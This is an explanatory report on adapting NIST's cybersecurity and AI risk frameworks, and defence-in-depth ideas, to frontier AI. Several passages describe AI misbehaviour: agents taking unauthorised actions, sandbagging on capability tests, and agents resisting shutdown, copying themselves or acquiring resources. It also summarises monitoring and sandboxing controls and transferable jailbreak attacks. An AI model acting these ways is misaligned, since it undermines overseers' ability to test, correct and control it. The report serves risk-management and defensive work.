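# Applying the NIST AI RMF and cybersecurity frameworks to frontier AI risk

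## What are the three approaches, and why take them from cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity frameworks are published schemes that help an organisation work out which protections it needs and which of those it lacks. The best known in the United States come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards and guidance, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Security teams first used these frameworks to defend computer networks. Since 2023, researchers and federal agencies have been adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them.

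Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for borrowing from cybersecurity in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They proposed that developers and policymakers use three kinds of framework together. One sorts protective work by function, another sorts it by stage of development, and the third starts from what attackers do. They wanted all three because they doubted that any single scheme would capture every risk from systems this complex.

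### What could go wrong

Ee and colleagues begin with misuse, such as people using a model to help build a biological weapon, plan a cyberattack or interfere with an election. Attackers can also target the model itself, either by stealing its weights (the numbers produced by training, which let whoever holds them run a copy) or by tampering with its training data to change how it behaves.

Accidents can happen without an attacker. In a 2016 experiment that Ee and colleagues cite, an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was labelling a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow in the background. Fewer than half of the graduate students who saw the results worked this out. Other harms, such as mass unemployment or the spread of misinformation, may not result from any single incident.

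AI systems can also act outside their instructions. In 2023 some experts had raised this as a possibility. By October 2026 three US agencies thought it pressing enough to write guidance for companies that train and test AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits, such as unauthorised financial transactions or contact with outside parties. Since September 2026, Executive Order 14434 has required US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes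 in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the new term implies no particular level of capability.

Safety and security overlap across these harms but have different aims. Safety work tries to keep a system from causing harm for any reason, while security work tries to keep adversaries from stealing, altering or exploiting it. The wolf classifier is a safety failure but not a security failure. Stolen weights are a security failure that may hurt nobody until someone runs the model. A user who gets past a model's safeguards with a crafted input and obtains dangerous instructions has caused both kinds of failure. Cybersecurity's methods were developed to deal with adversaries, so they probably fit the security problems better than the purely accidental ones.

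Frameworks, standards and controls also differ. A framework organises activities or outcomes and leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve them. A standard sets requirements specific enough for someone to check whether an organisation meets them. For the most safety-critical aircraft software, for example, the standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace every safety requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. A control is a single safeguard. For example, control AC-6 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of over 1,000 cybersecurity controls, limits each user and program to the access needed for its assigned tasks. A company can adopt a framework in good faith and still have weak controls, so outsiders learn rather little from being told only that a developer "follows" a framework.

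### Defence in depth

Ee and colleagues aim for defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that nobody relies on any one layer alone. They open with the example of a B-52 bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 23 January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms and began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism, the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

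Four layers sounds like a lot, but one accident accounted for three of them. This is why nuclear engineers, from whom Ee and colleagues take their principles, care about more than the number of layers:

- Redundancy means having backups, so that one failure does not leave the system bare.
- Diversity means building the layers differently, for instance with equipment from different manufacturers, so that they do not all share the same hidden defect.
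- Independence means that no single cause can defeat several layers at once.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had redundant power sources, but they were not independent enough. The 2011 tsunami disabled emergency generators and several backup batteries at the same time, when the external power lines were also down. Ee and colleagues cite an analysis that concluded the owner should have waterproofed some of this equipment or moved it to higher ground.

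Some simple arithmetic shows how much independence is worth. Suppose a system has three layers, and each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a 5% chance of some single cause that defeats all three. The probability of total failure becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

That is roughly fifty times worse. Adding a fourth layer that the same cause would also defeat only lowers the figure to about 5.0%, whereas cutting the chance of the shared cause from 5% to 1% lowers the three-layer figure to about 1.1%.

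The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find for AI. Engineers can estimate how often a switch or a pump fails, but Ee and colleagues note that software failures arise from the system as a whole, so there is no comparable failure rate to look up for each part. The 5% is also misleading in security because a capable attacker looks for the shared weakness. Ee and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which researchers automatically generated attacks on openly available language models and found that the attacks also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. If a developer uses one language model to check another's output, the two may therefore be less independent than they seem.

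### Why cybersecurity and not nuclear power

Nuclear power has the most developed version of defence in depth. One group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels, from preventing deviations from normal operation, through preventing damage to the reactor core, to limiting the consequences of an accident. Ee and colleagues keep the principles but argue against copying the scheme. Reactors come in a fairly small number of well-understood designs, and their accidents tend to follow a standard course, from core meltdown to the release of radioactive material. Operators can also return a plant to a safe state by shutting it down. Frontier AI, by contrast, has many possible designs and ways of failing.

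Cybersecurity looks closer, on their account, because it shares three features with frontier AI.

1. The systems keep changing. Cloud computing, remote work and personal devices undermined the old practice of defending a network's perimeter, and defenders had to move towards "zero trust", which grants no user or device access merely for being inside the network. In AI, the state of the art in 2016 was AlphaGo, a game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017.
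2. The threats keep changing. Researchers and companies were disclosing about 20,000 new vulnerabilities in common software each year when Ee and colleagues wrote, far too many to treat as equally urgent.
3. Determined adversaries look for weak points. In the SolarWinds attack, Russia-linked hackers used a supplier's software updates to infect 18,000 companies. Less skilled attackers matter too: in 2016 Twitter users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce highly offensive messages within 24 hours of its release.

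Cybersecurity has never settled on one version of defence in depth. Some practitioners sort controls into physical, technical and administrative ones, while others work inwards from the network's edge to its data. Ee and colleagues see this variety as a sensible response to an uncertain field, and their main lesson from it is that AI needs several schemes too. They may be right, but the variety alone is weak evidence, because it would also appear in a field that had no good way of measuring which scheme worked best.

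The comparison is weakest for the model itself. Ordinary software is code that people wrote and can read. Static analysis, a routine security check that scans code for bugs without running it, would find mistakes in the algorithms that train a model but not in the trained model. DO-178C's line-by-line tracing has the same problem because it requires code that people can interpret.

Flaws in a model are also harder to repair. The maker of ordinary software can usually rewrite the faulty lines and send out a patch, but a model's knowledge isn't stored in lines that can be rewritten. Ee and colleagues quote security researchers who consider it virtually impossible to remove knowledge from a model after training, so safeguards mostly work by stopping the model from revealing it. Methods of "machine unlearning" aim to remove knowledge, but in 2023 they were still a research topic. Leaving dangerous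 material out of the training data helps, though a model may still produce harmful output by generalising from what remains.

Similar difficulties arise after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. Participants pointed out that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Disconnecting one machine from the network may also fail to contain an agent with access to many tools and services.

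Cybersecurity and frontier AI risk also differ in who or what the defence is against. Ee and colleagues treated AI systems acting autonomously as a subset of malicious actors. NIST, NSA and CISA instead distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from the incidents they are concerned with, in which the AI system is the source and there may be no attacker.

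The analogy with cybersecurity is still useful despite these limits, mainly for the work around a model, such as controlling access, monitoring activity, assigning responsibility and responding to failures. It helps much less with making the model itself trustworthy.

### The three approaches

The functional approach divides risk management into essential kinds of activity and states the outcomes that each must achieve. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) both work this way; the functions of the AI RMF are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The advantage of this approach is that it includes measures, such as clear lines of responsibility and precautions against insiders, that help against many threats, including ones nobody has foreseen. Applied to the theft of model weights, it would lead a developer to decide who is responsible for access to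 the weights and how to check that the access rules are working. Its weakness is that it is general, so users can find it hard to tell which activities matter most or whether they have covered a particular threat.

The lifecycle approach assigns safety and security work to each stage of building and running a system. It is modeled on DevSecOps, which builds security into a continuous cycle of software development and operation. It aims to "shift left", meaning to deal with problems earlier, when fewer other components depend on the faulty part. For example, an AI developer would restrict access to the weights from the training stage, before there is a finished model to steal. The approach also draws attention to the decision to release a model and to monitoring afterwards. But developers using this approach can overlook governance and other work that runs through every stage, as well as what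 others do with their models, such as the autonomous agents that outside developers quickly began building on GPT-4 after OpenAI launched it.

The threat-based approach plans defences from a catalogue of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning their goals, general methods and specific ways of carrying those methods out. MITRE keeps one such catalogue for cyberattacks, called ATT&CK, and a counterpart for attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. Ee and colleagues call attacks on AI systems "effect on model", and they wanted a further catalogue for "effect on world", where someone uses a model to harm other people or systems. The threat-based approach can expose a gap in defences against weight theft that the other two approaches might leave. Some methods of replicating a model take no files out of the developer's network, so the usual tools for preventing data loss would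 not catch them. The approach does not cover harms that have no adversary, such as mass unemployment, because there are no TTPs to list.

Ee and colleagues advise starting with the functional approach and building up the others alongside it. They put the functional approach first because the AI RMF and the guidance around it were the most detailed material available in 2023. A developer first uses the approaches to find gaps, then picks the activities that matter most and backs each with several independent measures, for example by having separate teams work out how people might misuse a model. The measures should be stricter when the risk is greater. For some future systems, Ee and colleagues envision the precautions that governments use for national security, such as keeping computers physically disconnected from outside networks.

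They put regulation outside the scope of their work, so their seven recommendations would not by themselves oblige a developer to do anything. Several involve the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies launched in July 2023.

1. NIST or the Forum should establish which activities in the AI RMF have the highest priority for frontier developers.
2. NIST or an industry body should write a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI, as SP 800-53 does for cybersecurity.
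3. The Forum, NIST or both should set out a detailed frontier AI lifecycle, with safety and security work at each stage.
4. Developers, philanthropists and government funders should pursue research that supports a shift left.
5. MITRE, the Forum or developers should restructure ATLAS and expand it to cover more attacks on frontier models.
6. The same bodies should develop a common taxonomy of TTPs for malicious use of frontier models, and consider limiting public access to it.
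7. CISA should assess how frontier AI could affect the ten most vulnerable "National Critical Functions", services whose disruption would endanger the country, and repeat the exercise every one to two years.

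## How do the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the AI RMF work?

NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) as lists of outcomes. An outcome is a result that an organisation should achieve, such as verifying the identity of every user, service and device before granting access, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. The CSF covers an organisation's computers, networks and data, including the machines that store an AI model. The AI RMF covers AI systems and their effects on people, with security as one concern among several.

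### Inside the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST (2024) arranged version 2.0 of the CSF in three levels: six functions, 22 categories and 106 subcategories. The subcategories are the most specific outcomes.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the organisation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 31 | Leaders set, communicate and monitor a strategy for cybersecurity risk |
| Identify | 3 | 21 | The organisation knows its assets and the risks to them |
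| Protect | 5 | 22 | Safeguards are in use |
| Detect | 2 | 11 | Staff find and analyse possible attacks |
| Respond | 4 | 13 | Staff contain, investigate and report incidents |
| Recover | 2 | 8 | Staff restore the affected systems |

Govern has the most subcategories, partly because ten of them concern suppliers. NIST warns against treating the order or size of these lists as a guide to importance. An organisation works on the first four functions continuously, rather than in sequence, and keeps its plans for responding and recovering ready in case of an incident.

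A developer trying to prevent the theft of model weights could use PR.AA-05, the subcategory on access permissions in Protect's category for identity management, authentication and access control. To meet it, the developer writes the permissions into a policy, enforces and reviews them, and applies the principles of "least privilege" (people get only the access they need) and "separation of duties" (no one person controls a whole sensitive process). The CSF gives no further detail, but NIST publishes examples online, along with references that link outcomes to more specific material such as the controls in SP 800-53.

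### Tiers and profiles

Tiers describe how rigorously an organisation manages cybersecurity risk. There are four, and NIST's illustration of them includes how an organisation deals with its suppliers:

- At Tier 1 (Partial), it is generally unaware of the risks that come with its suppliers.
- At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), it knows about them but doesn't respond consistently or formally.
- At Tier 3 (Repeatable), it acts on them formally, for instance by putting baseline requirements into written agreements.
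- At Tier 4 (Adaptive), it acts on them using real-time or near real-time information.

Tiers are optional and describe management practices rather than how hard an organisation is to break into. NIST encourages organisations to move to a higher tier when their risks are greater or when the benefits justify the cost. Tier 2 might be sensible for a small firm with little worth stealing, but it would be hard to justify for a company that holds the weights of a frontier model.

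Profiles turn the list of outcomes into a plan. A Current Profile records which outcomes the organisation achieves now, and how far. A Target Profile records the ones it wants to achieve. NIST suggests using them in five steps:

1. Decide what the profile covers, which could be the whole organisation or a single threat.
2. Gather the relevant policies, requirements and information about risks.
3. Fill in the two profiles.
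4. Compare them, and write a plan that ranks the gaps.
5. Carry out the plan, update the profile and repeat as often as needed.

Here is an invented example for a developer worried about the theft of its weights:

| Outcome | Current | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-05: access permissions | 200 engineers can copy the weights | 15 can, each with a second person's approval | Remove permissions and build an approval step |
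| DE.CM-03: monitoring of staff activity | Staff keep logs but read them only after a complaint | Large transfers trigger an alert at any hour | Build the alerts and find people to answer them |
| RS.MI-01: containment of incidents | No rehearsed plan | Staff can cut off all access within 15 minutes | Write and rehearse a plan |
| ID.RA-10: assessment of critical suppliers | Staff assess each one before buying | Same | None |

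The comparison measures the developer's practice against a target the developer set itself, so the list of gaps will probably miss any threat the developer didn't consider when setting that target. One partial remedy is a Community Profile, a shared baseline for organisations with similar needs. NIST has been working on one for AI.

### Inside the AI RMF

NIST developed the AI RMF because Congress directed it, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to offer organisations a resource for managing AI risks. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to every sector. It has the same three levels as the CSF, with four functions,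 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

- **Govern** (6 categories, 19 subcategories) is about the organisation. It assigns responsibility for risk, trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans for failures in data or models that it gets from others.
- **Map** (5 categories, 18 subcategories) is about context. The organisation writes down what a system is for, who will use it and where, and what good and harm could result.
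- **Measure** (4 categories, 22 subcategories) is about testing. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it works reliably for its purpose, is safe, withstands attacks and mishaps, protects privacy, keeps harmful bias under control, produces results that people can explain, and has people who answer openly for it. The organisation tests for these, tracks risks over time and checks whether its measurements are any good.
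- **Manage** (4 categories, 13 subcategories) is about acting on the results. The organisation decides whether to go ahead, ranks the risks, responds to them and monitors the system in use.

Govern applies across the other three functions. Once it is in place, NIST expects most users to start with Map and continue to Measure or Manage, but they may perform the functions in any order and use only some of the categories and subcategories.

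The AI RMF covers incidents in much less detail than the CSF, whose Detect, Respond and Recover functions have 32 subcategories between them. The AI RMF's equivalents are mostly a few subcategories under Manage, such as 2.3 (responding to a previously unknown risk), 2.4 (being able to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use) and 4.3 (tracking incidents and telling the people affected). The AI RMF has no tiers, and although it uses current and target profiles, NIST chose not to provide a template for them.

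The Playbook, an online companion to the AI RMF, suggests actions for achieving the framework's outcomes. The draft that NIST released for comment in 2022 also included references and supplementary guidance. The Playbook is more concrete than the framework but equally voluntary. NIST tells organisations to use whichever suggestions suit them, so the Playbook doesn't set a minimum that every developer must reach.

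### One outcome in detail: Manage 1.1

Under Manage 1.1, an organisation determines whether an AI system achieves its "intended purposes" and objectives, and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying it. These are separate questions, because a model can meet its objectives and still be too dangerous to release.

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent that writes and runs programs on customers' machines, and must decide whether to release it. Manage 1.1 is only one sentence long, so the developer has to base most of its case on other outcomes. The entries below are invented, but each follows the subcategory named beside it.

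| Question | Outcome | What the developer might record |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent for? | Map 1.1 | Repairing code for professional programmers, on the assumption that they review its changes |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Map 1.5 | No release if it deletes files outside its assigned folder in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| What harm could it do? | Map 5.1 | The likelihood and severity of lost data, leaked passwords and help with cyberattacks |
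| Does it work? | Measure 2.3, 2.5 | Results from conditions like those on customers' machines, and where the results may not hold |
| Is it safe enough? | Measure 2.6 | Its failure rate against the limit, and whether it fails safely on tasks beyond its ability |
| What is still unmeasured? | Measure 1.1 | Its behaviour over weeks of unsupervised work |
| What risk remains? | Manage 1.4 | The remaining risks to customers and other users |
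| Who is responsible? | Govern 2.3 | The executives who took the decision |

Because Measure 2.3 concerns conditions similar to deployment, a high score on short programming puzzles would be weak evidence about an agent with access to a customer's files. NIST also wants test results to include measures of uncertainty, and notes that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest.

The uncertainty matters a great deal for rare failures. Suppose the developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no improper deletions. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs that chance to be at most 5% when *p* = 0.0001:

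(1 − 0.0001)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 30,000.

A thousand clean tests would only support a claim of about 3 in 1,000. Even 30,000 would be misleading if real customers set the agent different tasks from the testers. The AI RMF contains no confidence level or minimum number of tests, so a developer could reasonably argue for either figure. NIST is still working on how organisations should build evaluations: it released a draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in August and took comments until 6 October. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

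Several other matters are open too.

A frontier developer might need to make separate decisions about whether to proceed before it starts a large training run, before its own staff use the model, and before the public does. NIST describes an initial go/no-go decision after the Map function, but a developer that made only one such decision, just before release, could still claim to have met Manage 1.1.

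Authority is another. Executives take responsibility under Govern 2.3, but nobody outside the management chain needs to have the power to stop a release.

Unlike many other subcategories, Manage 1.1 also does not require the result to be documented. A developer could therefore keep thorough records of its tests without recording why it went ahead despite them.

The term "intended purposes" suits a coding agent better than a general-purpose model. Ee and colleagues point out that the capabilities, uses and risks of general-purpose systems are difficult to identify in full. If a developer's stated purpose is to help with a wide range of tasks, almost any capable model achieves it, so the first half of Manage 1.1 screens out few models.

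### How much risk is acceptable?

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It says outright that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk that an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. Each organisation sets its own under Map 1.5, and Measure 2.6 then comes down to a comparison:

remaining risk ≤ the organisation's own tolerance.

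Two developers can act consistently with the AI RMF and still make opposite release decisions about the same level of risk. If each estimates a 2% chance that its model will cause a major incident within a year, a developer that has set its limit at 1% will hold the model back, while one that has set its limit at 5% will release.

A developer could also raise its risk tolerance after disappointing test results. NIST implies that an organisation should define its tolerance before using the framework to manage risks, but it also expects tolerances to change over time. The framework does not prohibit such a change, provided that the developer documents the new tolerance.

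The AI RMF is flexible about risk tolerance because NIST wrote it for every use of AI, and an error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be intolerable in medicine. NIST tells organisations to follow existing laws and sector guidelines on tolerance, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance only where no such guidelines exist. This approach works best in sectors that already have settled limits.

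The concept of risk tolerance works less well for frontier AI. NIST defines it as an organisation's readiness to bear risk, yet most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the organisation. A developer can gain from a release without bearing all of the potential loss, so its tolerance is probably higher than the public's would be. NIST concedes that, while the problem of specifying tolerances is unresolved, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts, and catastrophic risk from frontier models seems likely to be one of them.

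The AI RMF is voluntary, but in one passage NIST comes close to setting a limit. It says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because it is already doing severe harm or because "catastrophic risks are present", development and release "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But NIST doesn't define a catastrophic risk or say how probable one must be to count as present, so two developers could read the same test results and disagree about whether to stop.

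### Why outcomes instead of steps?

The CSF outcome PR.AA-03 is that users, services and hardware are authenticated. It doesn't specify a method, so it still applies when technology changes, and a security team can apply it to an AI agent that logs in to other services. Prescribed steps, by contrast, go out of date. For example, a rule that staff must change their passwords every 90 days is useless for a system without passwords.

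Outcomes can also cover threats that nobody has identified yet, which a list of known attacks cannot do. Under Measure 3.1 an organisation tracks existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, and under Manage 2.4 it makes sure it can shut down a system that departs from its intended use, whatever the cause.

The drawback is that two developers can both claim conformity while doing very different things. Measure 1.3 of the AI RMF, for example, calls for regular assessments involving internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors. One developer might give an outside team full access for two months, while another asks colleagues from the next department to look over its results. Both would meet the first part of Measure 1.3. The second part, on consulting outsiders and affected communities, applies only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

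Some outcomes are also much easier to meet than they sound. Under Measure 2.7, the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. A developer could document that its defences are very weak and still meet the literal wording. Measure 2.6 is stricter because the developer must demonstrate that the system is safe, but the developer chooses the risk tolerance used to judge this.

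Replacing outcomes with fixed steps would make conformity easier to check, but developers might keep following steps that are no longer useful. A compromise is to keep the outcomes and attach more specific controls and evidence to them. Even without this change, a developer could let outsiders judge its claim of conformity by publishing which of the 72 outcomes it applies, how it tests each one and what limits it has set.

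### The revision of the AI RMF

NIST planned to review the AI RMF, with formal input from the AI community, no later than 2028, but the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 included an instruction to revise it. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* web page, the revision would eliminate references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

The changes to version 1.0 could be fairly small. Its text doesn't contain the terms "misinformation" or "climate change", so those parts of the instruction may matter more for companion documents. The closest outcome to climate change is Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. The instruction applies most clearly to Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. But that category also includes Govern 3.2, on defining who is responsible for human oversight of AI systems, which NIST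 would have to move or lose if it deleted the whole category. The instruction doesn't address risk tolerance or the vagueness of Manage 1.1, so carrying it out wouldn't fix the problems that matter most for frontier developers.

Industry groups worried that the revision might go further. On 13 February 2026 the American Bankers Association joined the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations in asking the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, to preserve the AI RMF's core structure and functions. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they argued that the framework gives everyone a common language, that a voluntary and non-prescriptive approach works across jurisdictions, and that companies have invested heavily in implementing it. The cost of switching is a fair reason to keep the structure,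 but it isn't evidence that the structure reduces risk. The flexibility these associations value also makes conformity hard for outsiders to judge.

In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed a revised AI RMF among its upcoming work, and in August a notice on its website read "A revised version is in progress." NIST updated a page for its AI programme on 30 September, after the executive order on "super intelligence", but announced no new version there, though it still listed contact details for an AI RMF team. NIST doesn't appear to have published even a draft by early October 2026, so developers are still using the January 2023 text.

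## What has been added to the NIST frameworks for frontier AI?

The AI RMF lists 72 outcomes but doesn't rank them by importance or set a minimum safeguard for any of them. In 2023, Ee and colleagues asked for two additions that would help: agreement on which activities matter most for frontier developers, and a detailed catalogue of controls. A university group has since written a ranking that developers could use today, although it has no official status. Work on the catalogue is much less advanced. NIST began adapting its cybersecurity controls to AI in 2025, but by 20 October 2026 it had produced only an outline of the first set, which is for uses such as predicting when a machine will break down.

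### Berkeley's ranking of outcomes

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AI RMF for developers of large general-purpose models. Most of the team worked on it at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The profile ranks 11 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories as high priority. These make up nine steps, which the team regards as the minimum for anyone using the profile.

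| Subcategory | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 | Takes on the risk work that it has the information and ability to do |
| Map 1.5 | Sets thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Map 1.1 | Identifies foreseeable uses, misuses and effects on people |
| Map 5.1 | Works out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm |
| Measure 1.1 | Has "red teams" attack and probe the model to find dangerous capabilities and weaknesses |
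| Measure 1.1, 3.2 | Keeps track of important risks that it can't yet measure |
| Manage 1.3, 2.3, 2.4 | Reduces risk throughout the model's life, for instance by independent audits, gradual scaling and staged release |
| Govern 4.2 | Tells regulators, users, downstream developers and affected communities about the risks |
| Manage 1.1 | Checks or updates all of the above before deciding whether to go ahead |

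The guidance from Barrett and colleagues improves Manage 1.1 the most. They recommend a decision at each major stage or investment, rather than a single one shortly before release. Before a much larger training run, for example, a developer would review its list of misuses and the red teams' findings on the previous model, and check the results against its thresholds. They also recommend that developers record which risk controls they considered and why they chose the ones they did, which comes close to the written reasons that Manage 1.1 lacks.

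Thresholds remain harder to set. To illustrate Map 1.5, Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's passage about stopping work when catastrophic risks are present. A developer relying on that passage alone would still have to choose a numerical threshold.

On catastrophic risk the profile is broader than anything NIST has published. Under Map 5.1 a developer considers six factors that could make harm severe:

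- bias that affects many people in the same way
- damage to social trust or democratic processes
- correlated failures, where many organisations depend on one model and it fails them all together
- misuse for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- the ability to manipulate or deceive people
- loss of understanding and control of the system

Version 1.1, of January 2025, added material on "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability in a test of dangerous capabilities. Sandbagging could undermine several of the nine steps at once, because many of them depend on the same test results. If sandbagging hides a capability from the red team, the developer will underestimate the harm under Map 5.1, compare that underestimate with its threshold and then approve the release.

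Surprisingly, the minimum omits the protection of model weights. Barrett and colleagues added resources on it to version 1.1 under Measure 2.7, but that isn't one of the 11 high-priority subcategories. Neither is Measure 2.6, under which a developer demonstrates that its system is safe. A careful developer would probably deal with theft under Manage 1.3, which covers responses to high-priority risks, but a less careful one could follow the nine steps as written and leave its weights poorly guarded.

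The ranking has been fairly stable. Ee and colleagues reproduced the same nine steps from a 2023 draft, and the later changes are mostly to wording, such as adding staged release to the examples of risk reduction. But largely the same group wrote both versions, so the stability doesn't independently confirm that these are the right 11. A consensus would require NIST or the Frontier Model Forum to endorse this list or produce another, and neither of NIST's AI profiles does so.

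Barrett and colleagues also tested their draft guidance retrospectively on existing foundation models. Such a trial can expose instructions that are too vague to apply, but it can't show whether the guidance would have led a developer to delay or cancel a release, because no decision depended on the result.

### A companion profile for agents

Version 1.1 deferred AI agents to later work, and in February 2026 the Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page profile for them, which also builds on the AI RMF. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Under the profile, developers of L4 and L5 agents should add an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions that depend on the agent's role.

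Its longest guidance is about loss of control, which includes agents that resist shutdown, copy themselves or acquire resources on their own. The profile recommends three tiers of oversight:

1. Automated systems monitor routine actions.
2. People review unusual or high-stakes actions.
3. A senior committee deals with the most critical cases.

If the coding agent discussed under Manage 1.1 repairs code overnight without asking anyone, an automated monitor might cut off its access as soon as it opens a folder outside its assignment. A person would then find out what happened before anyone switched the agent back on. The profile also recommends that developers guard against an agent getting around the shutdown.

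When developers can't see enough of an agent's reasoning, the paper recommends treating the agent as untrusted, which means running it in a sealed-off environment and checking its actions from outside. This is a sensible default because developers don't have to establish the agent's intentions first. However, the environment must actually contain the agent, and the paper acknowledges that methods for measuring deception and unexpected behaviour are still underdeveloped. It also allows "guardian" AI systems to supervise other agents in lower-stakes settings, though a guardian built on the same model as the agent it supervises could have the same blind spots.

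### Turning a threshold into a rule

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) discuss thresholds in more detail in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which combines AI developers' practices with risk management from older industries. They propose that a developer first set a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity, and then translate it into two measurable indicators. A "key risk indicator", such as the model's score on a test of hacking skills, tracks how dangerous the model is. A "key control indicator" tracks how well the safeguards work. The developer then commits that if the risk indicator passes a certain value, the control indicator must also reach a certain value.

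An example with made-up numbers shows how the parts connect. Suppose that 20 groups a year would try to use a model for a major cyberattack, and that each would have a 1% chance of success if the model had no safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year.

If the developer tolerates no more than 0.01 a year, its safeguards must stop a share *s* of the attempts such that

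0.2 × (1 − *s*) ≤ 0.01, which gives *s* ≥ 0.95.

The rule might then be that any model above a certain hacking score needs safeguards that stop at least 95% of attempts.

Unlike Map 1.5, this exposes the developer's reasoning to criticism. An outsider could argue that the chance of success is nearer 5% than 1%, in which case the safeguards would have to stop 99% of attempts, or could object to the tolerance itself. But nobody has good data for most of these inputs, and a developer under commercial pressure can easily find plausible numbers that permit a release. Even so, a poorly supported estimate is better than an unstated one, as long as the developer publishes it. Several developers' safety policies include broadly similar if-then rules based on capability thresholds.

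### What NIST's own profiles cover

NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions, with each action tied to a subcategory of the AI RMF. Some of the risks relate directly to catastrophe, such as easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with cyberattacks. Others, such as false statements and intellectual property infringement, concern almost any business that uses a chatbot.

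NIST chose to limit AI 600-1 to risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so loss of control is not among the 12 it covers. This was a defensible choice for a general guide in 2024, but it leaves a large gap for the companies building the most advanced systems. The profile also does not rank its 200 or so actions. One is to set minimum criteria for performance or assurance and review them in go/no-go decisions. This is close to what Barrett and colleagues recommend, but the profile does not mark it as more important than the rest. Version 1.1 of Barrett and colleagues' own profile includes actions from AI 600-1, so a frontier developer loses little by starting with theirs.

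NIST's other profile for AI does set priorities, but for cybersecurity. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply the outcomes of the CSF to three focus areas:

- **Secure:** protecting AI systems and their components.
- **Defend:** using AI to improve an organisation's cybersecurity.
- **Thwart:** building resilience against attackers who use AI.

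The draft has one table for each of the CSF's six functions. As Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains, the tables discuss what AI changes in each focus area and propose a priority from 1 to 3 for each subcategory. The row below is an invented example for a frontier developer, using this layout for PR.AA-05, the subcategory on access permissions.

| Focus area | What PR.AA-05 could involve |
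|---|---|
| Secure | The training system can write new weights but can't send them outside the network |
| Defend | An AI tool that looks for intruders can read the security logs but can't change anyone's permissions |
| Thwart | Staff confirm any urgent request for access through a second channel, in case an attacker has cloned a manager's voice |

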